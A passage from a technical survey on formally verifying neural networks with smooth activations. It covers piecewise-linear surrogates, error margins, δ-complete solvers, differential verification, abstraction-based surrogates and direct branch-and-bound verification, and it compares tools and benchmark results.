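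Liu also treats the neighbourhood of the equilibrium separately, after dividing the rate of decrease by a quantity that goes to zero equally fast. In the example, dividing dV/dt by x² gives −2 + 2x², which is −2 at the equilibrium. Liu verified Lyapunov functions built from tanh networks this way, without a surrogate. For a two-variable model of a power system, α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on a GPU, and dReal, a solver for nonlinear arithmetic, took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs. For a ten-variable system, Liu tested more than a million random points and found no violation, but presents this only as numerical evidence.

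### What a finer surrogate can fix

| Cause of failure | Effect of a finer surrogate |
|---|---|
| f violates the property | none, since the proof has to fail |
| Φ_f is between 0 and 4τ | the proof succeeds once τ < Φ_f/4 |
| g leads by 2τ or less at the nominal input | some radius becomes provable once τ is below a quarter of f's lead there |
| The shrunken safe set is empty | the set reappears, but the outputs of g must also fit inside it |
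| The property has no slack | none in general, as long as τ is positive |
| The verifier runs out of time | usually harmful, because g has more pieces |

With straight pieces of width h, the error recursion gives a τ proportional to h², so we can make τ as small as we like by reducing h. Refining g will therefore eventually prove every property with Φ_f > 0 and refute every property with Φ_f < 0. If Φ_f = 0, the refinement may never end. A finer surrogate doesn't reduce the allowances for rounding and solver error, so these set a minimum for the required margin.

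Schwartz and colleagues describe an early method that refines in this way for networks with curved activations. It starts with wide subintervals and narrows them if the property remains unproved. Starting coarse is sensible because we don't know Φ_f in advance. An attack on f gives an upper bound on Φ_f, which helps us choose the first surrogate. If the smallest margin the attack finds is 0.1, success is guaranteed only for some τ below 0.025.

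### The step-envelope theorem

Li and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for step functions. They divide each neuron's pre-activation range into segments no wider than Δ and use the activation's lowest and highest values on each segment as constant bounds. For a given input, they propagate lower and upper values for every neuron through the network, which gives lower and upper bounds on the correct class's lead over a rival.

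Let m* be the true minimum of that lead over the region. Minimising the two bounds over the region gives two numbers, one on each side of m* and each within C_net·Δ of it. The constant is

C_net = 2 · Σ_l M_l · (M_(l+1)‖W_(l+1)‖ · … · M_L‖W_L‖)

where M_l is the steepest slope of the activation in layer l and ‖W_l‖ is the largest absolute row sum. Li and colleagues conclude that the method gives a definite verdict for any nonzero m* if

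Δ < |m*| / (2C_net)

Both numbers are then positive, which proves that the correct class beats this rival, or both are negative, which proves a violation. Their own theorem supports a weaker requirement, Δ < |m*|/C_net, which ensures that both numbers have the same sign as m* because each is within C_net·Δ of it.

Because the steps enclose f, whereas a surrogate with an output margin only approximates it, the verifier can check the original property without the 2τ. The width of the enclosure can also vary from input to input, while τ has to cover the worst input in the region. However, the solver has to track two values per neuron, so an ordinary ReLU verifier won't work without changes. The error bound also shrinks more slowly, because halving the width of the steps only halves it instead of dividing it by four.

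Li and colleagues tested a sigmoid MNIST classifier, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, on ten images from each class. The share of truly robust images fell from 94% at radius 0.02 to 1% at radius 0.18. As the number of segments per neuron rose from 2 to 64, the share of images with a definite verdict moved towards 100% at every radius.

This success rate counts refutations as well as proofs. At radius 0.18, only one image in 100 is robust, so a high rate consists almost entirely of refutations. The test therefore supports the claim that finer steps settle more cases, but it doesn't measure how many robust images a given number of segments can certify.

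### δ-complete decision procedures

Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic offer another way to make a tolerance explicit. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, consider formulas that ask whether a solution exists, such as an input that violates a property. They weaken each formula by a small δ, so that F(x) = 0 becomes |F(x)| ≤ δ. A δ-complete procedure always returns one of two answers:

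- "unsat", meaning that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-sat", meaning that the weakened formula has one.

If both statements are true, the solver may return either answer. An "unsat" answer is an exact proof, while a "δ-sat" answer may be due only to the weakening.

The freedom to give either answer makes the problem decidable when the variables are bounded. For a single equation F(x) = 0, a solver can compute F to within δ/8 on a grid so fine that F changes by less than δ/4 between any point and some nearby grid point. If any computed value is below δ/2 in absolute value, the true |F| there is below 5δ/8, so the answer is "δ-sat". Otherwise |F| is at least 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore at least δ/8 everywhere, so the answer is "unsat". Gao and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for functions such as exp and sin. Practical solvers use interval arithmetic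 to discard boxes of inputs instead of checking a full grid.

*Verisig* (2018) shows that questions about the outputs of sigmoid networks are decidable in this weakened sense. Exact answers are harder because they are linked to Tarski's problem, as Isac and colleagues proved. For classification margins, the step-envelope theorem helps explain why the hard part is recognising a margin of exactly zero, since refinement settles every nonzero margin.

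With an exact verifier, verifying through a surrogate gives the same kind of answer as a δ-complete procedure with δ = 4τ. It shows either that f is robust or that f comes within 4τ of a violation, because the margin of f at a counterexample from g is at most 4τ.

Gao and colleagues argue that a "δ-sat" answer is useful because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe can hardly count as safe. The argument is convincing for a physical system that constantly undergoes small disturbances, if δ is about the size of those disturbances. It is weaker for a classifier, because only rounding perturbs a deployed network's scores, and a network with a small positive margin over the whole region is still fully robust there. Also, 4τ may not be small. With Xiang and Shao's gap bound of 26.12 for a random ReLU network, it would be more than 104.

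Reducing δ doesn't solve the problem near an equilibrium. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) notes that the equilibrium satisfies the weakened formula for every δ > 0, so conditions near it can be hard to verify directly with dReal, which is δ-complete.

### The price of a small margin

The earlier network, with two hidden tanh layers and row sums of 4 and 3, illustrates how many pieces a small margin requires. Its recursion gives τ = 15δ, where δ is now the activation error of one neuron. Guaranteed success requires 4τ < Φ_f, or δ < Φ_f/60. Since δ is at most 0.0962h², h < 0.416·√Φ_f is enough. For the step functions, C_net is 2 × (12 + 3 + 1) = 32, so Li and colleagues' stated condition is Δ < Φ_f/64. The table assumes that every hidden neuron's pre-activation has a range of width 4.

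| Φ_f | τ must be below | Straight pieces per neuron | Steps per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 10 | 257 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 31 | 2,561 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 97 | 25,601 |

A margin ten times smaller takes about three times as many straight pieces, or ten times as many steps. (The weaker requirement on Δ halves the last column.) These are worst-case numbers, and the MNIST test suggests that far fewer steps are often enough.

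Placing the pieces better doesn't change the square-root growth. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) explains that the number of pieces needed for a given error depends on the curve's second derivative, so nearly straight stretches need fewer. But any curved stretch needs a number proportional to 1/√δ. *Precomputable Trade-off Between Error and Breakpoints in Piecewise Linearization* (2023) proves a similar limit for loss functions, which give the expected shortfall when demand is random. For an interval of width w and an error ε, its method needs at most about 0.5·√(w/ε) breakpoints for continuous distributions, and in the worst case any method needs at least 0.36·√(w/ε).

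Duguet, Ngueveu and Lamothe (2026), in *On the Minimum Number of Linear Pieces Required to Approximate Nonlinear Functions*, review work on finding the fewest possible pieces. They want fewer pieces because a mixed-integer model needs more constraints and more continuous and binary variables as the number of pieces grows, and larger models tend to take longer to solve. For functions of one variable, which include activation functions, an existing algorithm solves every benchmark in negligible time. No exact method exists for general functions of two variables.

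The number of binary variables depends heavily on the encoding. The standard encoding uses one for each piece, while Li and colleagues number the pieces in binary, so doubling the pieces adds only one variable per choice. In their step-function model, going from 2 to 64 segments raised the count from 96 to 3,072 with the standard encoding and from 48 to 288 with theirs. These counts probably describe only part of the network, because the standard model has only 112 continuous variables, fewer than the network's 784 inputs. With the shorter encoding, however, the number of continuous variables rose from 208 to 3,184.

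Using fewer binary variables doesn't necessarily reduce the number of cases. With 96 hidden neurons, doubling the pieces per neuron multiplies the number of combinations by 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, though most combinations can't occur for any input in the region. For ReLU networks with L hidden layers, n inputs and P neurons, Li and colleagues give a bound on the reachable combinations that grows like P^(L·n) when L and n are fixed. A neuron with many straight pieces is a weighted sum of ReLUs, so doubling the pieces roughly doubles P. With two inputs and two hidden layers, this multiplies the bound by 16, so a controller with few inputs can use a much finer surrogate. With a 784-pixel image as input, the factor is 2¹⁵⁶⁸, and the bound gives no useful limit on the solving time.

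## Reducing the margin that is needed

A finer surrogate reduces τ, but it has more straight pieces and usually takes longer to verify. We can often reduce the required margin with the same surrogate by describing the gap between the networks in more detail than a single number allows.

### Splitting the input region

A single τ has to cover the input where the networks differ most, which may be far from the input where the margin is smallest. If we split the region, each part can have its own τ, and proving the property on every part proves it on the whole region.

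In the tanh example with corners at the integers, the region [0.05, 1.95] was inconclusive because Φ_g is 0.076 and the required margin is 0.192. The required margin uses the largest value of the interpolation formula. At a given x in [0, 1], the formula bounds the gap by 0.3849·x(1 − x), which is small near 0, where the margin is also small. With this bound, three parts are enough for a proof.

| Part | τ on this part | Required margin 2τ | Φ_g on this part |
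|---|---|---|---|
| [0.05, 0.1] | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.076 |
| [0.1, 0.25] | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.152 |
| [0.25, 1.95] | 0.096 | 0.192 | 0.381 |

Each additional part roughly halves the uncertified interval next to 0, because a part ending at a small number b can start at about b/2.

Splitting can also make the gap analysis more accurate. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, illustrate this with 3x − x on [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4] for the whole interval and [−3, 3] if we treat the two halves separately, while the true range is [−2, 2].

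The drawback of splitting is that each part needs its own gap bound and verifier run, although the runs can go in parallel. Halving the range of every input produces 32 parts for a controller with five inputs and 2⁷⁸⁴ for an image with 784 pixels. With many inputs, we have to choose which ones to split. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) compares the gradients of the two networks to find the input that affects their difference most.

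### Bounding the gap in the lead

The margin of 2τ covers the case where the correct class loses τ and a rival gains τ at the same input. If both scores depend on the same hidden neurons, that may be impossible. We can instead compute a bound κ_j on how far the lead over rival j can differ between f and g, and require

g_c(x) − g_j(x) > κ_j for every j ≠ c

Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, each with an error of at most 0.1. The correct class weights them by 2 and 1, and a rival weights them by 1.5 and −0.5. Their scores can be off by at most 0.3 and 0.2, so τ = 0.3 and the required margin is 0.6. But the correct class's lead over the rival weights the neurons by 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so it can be off by at most 0.2.

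Murray handles rounding this way, bounding the error separately for each pair of classes and subtracting the bound from that pair's margin. With ten classes, this takes nine bounds instead of one. If we use the layerwise recursion, the bounds differ only in the last layer, so the extra work is small. The method gains nothing in the tanh example, because the two scores have weights of 1 and −1, so their errors add up.

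### Keeping the sign of the error

On [0, 2], tanh is never below p, so the lead on the surrogate g is never larger than the true lead. A positive lead on g is therefore enough, and no margin is needed. At the worst input within distance r, the lead on g is 2p(1 − r), which is positive for every r below 1. The certified radius rises from 0.874 to the true radius of 1.

The same idea helps when only some of the errors are favourable. Let v_k be the weight of hidden neuron k in the lead over a rival, and suppose every activation in f exceeds the matching one in g by between 0 and δ. Then only neurons with negative v_k can make the lead on f smaller than the lead on g, and the required margin is

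δ · (sum of |v_k| over the neurons with v_k < 0)

With weights 3, −1, 2 and −0.5 and δ = 0.0241, the margin is 0.036. Without the signs, all four weights count and the margin is 0.157.

Putting a corner at 0, where tanh changes the direction it bends, helps because the error then has one sign on each straight piece. If a neuron's pre-activation can be positive or negative, so can its error, and the neuron's weight counts toward the margin whether the weight is positive or negative. In deeper layers, positive and negative weights mix the errors, so the benefit is usually smaller. Tracking the errors takes little extra work, since it needs two numbers per neuron instead of one.

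### Bounds that vary with the input

Instead of splitting the region, we can make the allowance a function of x and put it into the query. In the tanh example, 0.3849·x(1 − x) is at most 0.3849x, and the gap never exceeds 0.0962 on [0, 2]. A valid allowance for each score is therefore

τ(x) = min(0.3849x, 0.0962) = 0.0962 − ReLU(0.0962 − 0.3849x)

which adds one ReLU to the surrogate. For x between 0 and 1, the lead on g is 1.5232x and the required margin 2τ(x) is at most 0.7698x, so the proof succeeds for every positive x. This also recovers the full radius of 1, without using the sign of the error.

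A linear function of the input is even easier to encode. In the one-input example from *SimCert*, with x in [−1, 1], the worst-case bound is 0.54, but the original's output exceeds the compressed network's by at most 0.03x + 0.40. To prove an upper limit on the original's output, we only need to add this amount, at most 0.43, to the compressed network's output.

The surrogate has to carry this allowance to its output. One extra neuron per hidden layer is enough if we add a constant to keep the value non-negative and subtract it at the output. The benefit depends on the verifier, because a method that bounds the score and the allowance separately ignores how they depend on each other and may do no better than with a constant τ.

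### Refining only where it matters

The earlier network with two hidden tanh layers had τ = 0.3615, of which the first layer contributed 0.2892. Halving the spacing of the corners in the first layer alone divides its contribution by four and reduces τ to 0.1446. Halving the spacing in both layers reduces τ to 0.0904. If the layers have equally many neurons, refining only the first layer achieves 80% of that total reduction with half of the extra pieces.

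We can use a spurious counterexample to choose which neurons to refine next. We run both networks on it, measure the activation error at each neuron, and multiply that error by the rate at which the lead changes with the neuron's output. The neurons with the largest products are good candidates for extra corners. The largest gap in the region may occur at another input, so the refined surrogate still needs a new proof of τ and then another verifier run.

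Giving each neuron its own approximation also helps, because neurons in the same layer can have very different input ranges. Kern and colleagues used a separate polynomial for each neuron, which reduced the error by a factor of at least 4.7 compared with one polynomial per layer. But we should judge a refinement by its effect on the output. In the small sigmoid network that Zhang and colleagues analysed, lines that fit the curve more closely gave a worse bound on the difference between the scores.

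### Tracking both networks together

Differential verification computes the difference between two networks layer by layer, instead of bounding each network's output separately and subtracting the ranges. For tanh and p, subtracting the ranges gave a bound about twelve times the true gap.

The method pairs each neuron in f with one in g. Let h and h′ be the outputs of a layer in f and g, and let W and W′ be the weights of the next layer. Apart from the biases, the difference between the next weighted sums is

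Wh − W′h′ = (W − W′)h + W′(h − h′)

The first term is small if compression barely changed the weights, and zero if the surrogate changes only the activation functions. The second term carries forward the difference accumulated so far.

The activation functions come next. With weighted sums z in f and z′ in g, a smooth activation σ and its piecewise-linear replacement p, we can write

σ(z) − p(z′) = [σ(z) − σ(z′)] + [σ(z′) − p(z′)]

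The second bracket is the activation error, which we can bound as before. The first compares two points on the same smooth curve. *DiffRNN* (2020) bounds such differences in recurrent networks by treating one neuron's value and the difference between the neurons as two variables. If these bounds remain functions of the network's input, errors from different neurons can cancel in later layers, which the layerwise recursion for τ doesn't allow.

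*NeuroDiff* shows how much this matters by comparing a ReLU network, which has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Bounds on the difference | Resulting τ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound each network separately, then subtract | [−21.83, 21.12] | 21.83 |
| Track the difference through the layers (ReluDiff) | [−3.11, 2.56] | 3.11 |
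| Also bound each ReLU difference with sloping planes | [−1.97, 1.42] | 1.97 |
| Also use a symbol for a hidden difference, so that it can cancel later | [−1.65, 1.18] | 1.65 |

Paulsen and Wang add symbols selectively, since each one increases the computing time and using too many can even make the result worse.

Merging two networks into one that outputs their difference does not automatically give the same benefit. Paulsen and colleagues merged a network with an identical copy and used existing tools to try to prove that the difference is almost zero. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly could not prove it in any amount of time. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second. Across their benchmark of 842 properties, ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool proved more than 413.

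Newer tools track the difference with zonotopes, which are sets made of a centre plus a weighted sum of bounded variables. In an example in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), tracking the difference between two copies of a network gives exactly [0, 0]. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) found that differential zonotopes made it possible to prove gap bounds on larger input regions, but slowed down proofs that two networks always choose the same class. The transfer argument needs a gap bound, so differential zonotopes suit it.

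The main limitation is that the neurons of the surrogate and f have to correspond. A surrogate that keeps f's weights and replaces only its activation functions is ideal. A small network trained from scratch to imitate f, like the surrogates of Xiang and Shao, has no natural pairing with it. Pruned networks are in between, because some neurons are missing but the rest still match. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li restore the pairing by putting each removed neuron back with an output of zero, so the difference at that neuron is the whole output of its match in f.

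### Guarantees for most inputs

*SimCert* uses the tracked difference for its weaker guarantee, which covers only a chosen share of the inputs. It assumes a probability distribution for the inputs and applies Bernstein's inequality to the linear bounds on the difference. This inequality uses the variance of the bounds as well as their range, which helps when the difference varies little. In the one-input example, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.5 for 23.6% of the inputs, compared with 13.9% for Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the variance.

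Li, Song and Li compared the two kinds of guarantee on pruned ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, perturbing 30 randomly chosen pixels. The table gives the largest perturbation radius for which each guarantee holds. These radii describe agreement between the two networks and don't certify a classification.

| Pruning ratio | Limit on the gap | Radius, all inputs | Radius, 99.99% of inputs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
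| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.350 | 16.8% |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.439 | 19.3% |

Only NeuroDiff's radii hold for all inputs, so only they support the transfer argument. If we combine a 99.99% bound with a complete proof about g, we can conclude only that f meets the property on at least 99.99% of the region. That could be useful for random sensor noise that matches the assumed distribution, but not against an attacker. Since the weaker guarantee adds so little radius here, the deterministic bound seems the better choice for a safety proof.

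### Carrying the error inside the model

An output margin treats the errors in different outputs as independent, even if they come from the same neuron. Suppose a network has the outputs

y₁ = 0.45 + tanh(x) and y₂ = 1.45 − tanh(x)

and the unsafe set is y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≥ 1. The outputs always sum to 1.9, so they can never both reach 1. If the surrogate replaces tanh with p, its outputs also sum to 1.9, and both equal 0.95 when p(x) = 0.5. The output-gap bound is 0.0962, so the enlarged unsafe set starts at 0.9038 in both directions and contains this point. The proof therefore fails.

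The original is unsafe there only if both of its outputs are at least 0.05 higher than the surrogate's. But if tanh(x) = p(x) + e, the outputs are 0.95 + e and 0.95 − e, so one rises only when the other falls. If we add e to the surrogate as a variable between −0.0962 and 0.0962, the verifier can use this fact and the proof succeeds. We could also have proved a separate gap bound for y₁ + y₂, but only if we had known in advance that this sum mattered.

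An error variable inside the network also has no effect when a later ReLU is off, whereas τ must include that error if the ReLU is on anywhere in the region. This approach requires one more variable for every smooth neuron and a verifier that accepts these variables. The step envelopes of Li and colleagues instead use a lower and an upper value for each neuron.

Many direct verifiers keep the error inside the model by enclosing each activation between two lines. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, make the slopes of these lines adjustable. A line with slope α touches the sigmoid where

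cosh(x) = 1/(2α) − 1

which has a positive and a negative solution, one for the upper line and one for the lower. For α = 0.2, the lines are 0.2x + 0.531 and 0.2x + 0.469, and they enclose the sigmoid on [−2, 2]. The method then adjusts all the slopes together to get the best bound on the property, so it doesn't need to decide in advance which neurons matter.

On random sigmoid networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, this took about 10 seconds on average, compared with 83 for α-CROWN, and gave slightly tighter bounds. On small networks it was hundreds of times faster, but its bounds were often looser. Chevalier and colleagues attribute this to the crude interval ranges they started from. A τ computed from such ranges would have the same weakness.

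### Surrogates that err on the safe side by construction

If the surrogate g is never below f, any upper limit proved on g also holds for f, without a τ. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds such surrogates for ReLU networks with one output. The method first splits each hidden neuron into copies, so that increasing a copy's value either always raises the output or always lowers it, and its outgoing weights all have the same sign. This creates up to four times as many neurons but doesn't change the function. It can then merge neurons of the same type, down to four per hidden layer.

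For example, let s and t be non-negative outputs of the previous layer, and let the network output 3·ReLU(2s − t) + ReLU(s + t). Increasing the value of either neuron raises the output. The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights, which gives the surrogate 4·ReLU(2s + t). The surrogate's output is never lower than the original's, but it can be much higher. At s = t = 1, the original outputs 5 and the surrogate outputs 12.

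Merging can therefore produce spurious counterexamples, which Elboher and colleagues use to decide which neurons to separate again. This method made the verifier Marabou significantly faster in most cases on the ACAS Xu networks. The specification stays unchanged, but the surrogate's excess still reduces the slack, as a margin would.

The same classification works for smooth activations that always increase, such as tanh. We give each neuron that raises the output a piecewise-linear curve on or above tanh, and each neuron that lowers it a curve on or below tanh. By induction over the layers, each neuron's error can only raise the output, so the surrogate is never below the original. This at most doubles the number of neurons, since the signs of the outgoing weights matter only for merging. An ordinary ReLU verifier can check the result, and the surrogate's excess over the original varies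 with the input instead of being fixed at the worst case. But a neuron's direction depends on the output, so a classifier needs a different surrogate for each rival class. GELU needs extra treatment because it isn't always increasing.

### Verifying the smooth network directly

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method of Shi and colleagues, needs no surrogate and therefore no margin for surrogate error. Before verification starts, it computes a table of good points at which to split each activation's range. During verification, it splits a range only where it estimates that doing so will improve the bound, whereas a piecewise-linear surrogate fixes the pieces of every neuron in advance.

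The table shows results on 100 images per network, with a time limit of 300 seconds for the CIFAR-10 networks. For CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues first removed images that a simple bounding method could verify and images on which an attack succeeded. A size of 4 × 100 means four layers with 100 neurons each.

| Network | Verified without splitting | Verified by GenBaB | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
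| MNIST, tanh, 6 × 100 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| MNIST, tanh, 6 × 200 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| MNIST, sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh, 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU, 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, GELU, 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 | 100 |

These results are from the February 2025 version of the work, which appeared as *Neural Network Verification with BaB for General Nonlinearities* (2025). GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2023 and 2024.

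The difference between the last two columns is the most a surrogate could add. It is large for some networks, such as the biggest GELU network, where 61 images are left. But that network has up to 2,000 smooth neurons, and a surrogate with ten straight pieces for each would need around 18,000 ReLUs. Exact verification at that size looks unrealistic, since verifying the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, took 83 seconds on average. Shi and colleagues suggest that splitting helped little on the 6 × 100 tanh network because the initial bounds were too loose, and loose bounds would probably also make τ large.

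Complexity theory gives no reason to prefer the surrogate either. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that a robust version of the verification problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU networks, even if they are only six neurons wide. Exact ReLU verification is also NP-complete. It therefore makes sense to run a direct verifier first and keep the surrogate for small networks and for cases the direct verifier can't resolve.

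### Training for larger margins

If we can still change the original network, we can train it to have smaller weights in the later layers. This reduces τ, which makes the transfer easier if the network can keep its margins. In the network with two hidden tanh layers, halving the row sums from 4 and 3 to 2 and 1.5 reduces τ from 0.3615 to 0.108.

We can also train f and g together. Xu and Singh do this for pruned and quantised networks, averaging the loss over the full network and its compressed copies. Each loss combines ordinary accuracy with a bound on the worst-case loss in the perturbation region. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so for quantisation they train against the worst small change to the weights instead of differentiating through the rounding. For a piecewise-linear surrogate, one could add 2τ to every rival's score in the worst-case loss of g, to train for exactly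 the margin that the transfer needs.

Such training usually reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat, and it replaces the original network, so it can't help with a network already in use. The weights also change throughout training, so we have to prove τ again for the final pair.
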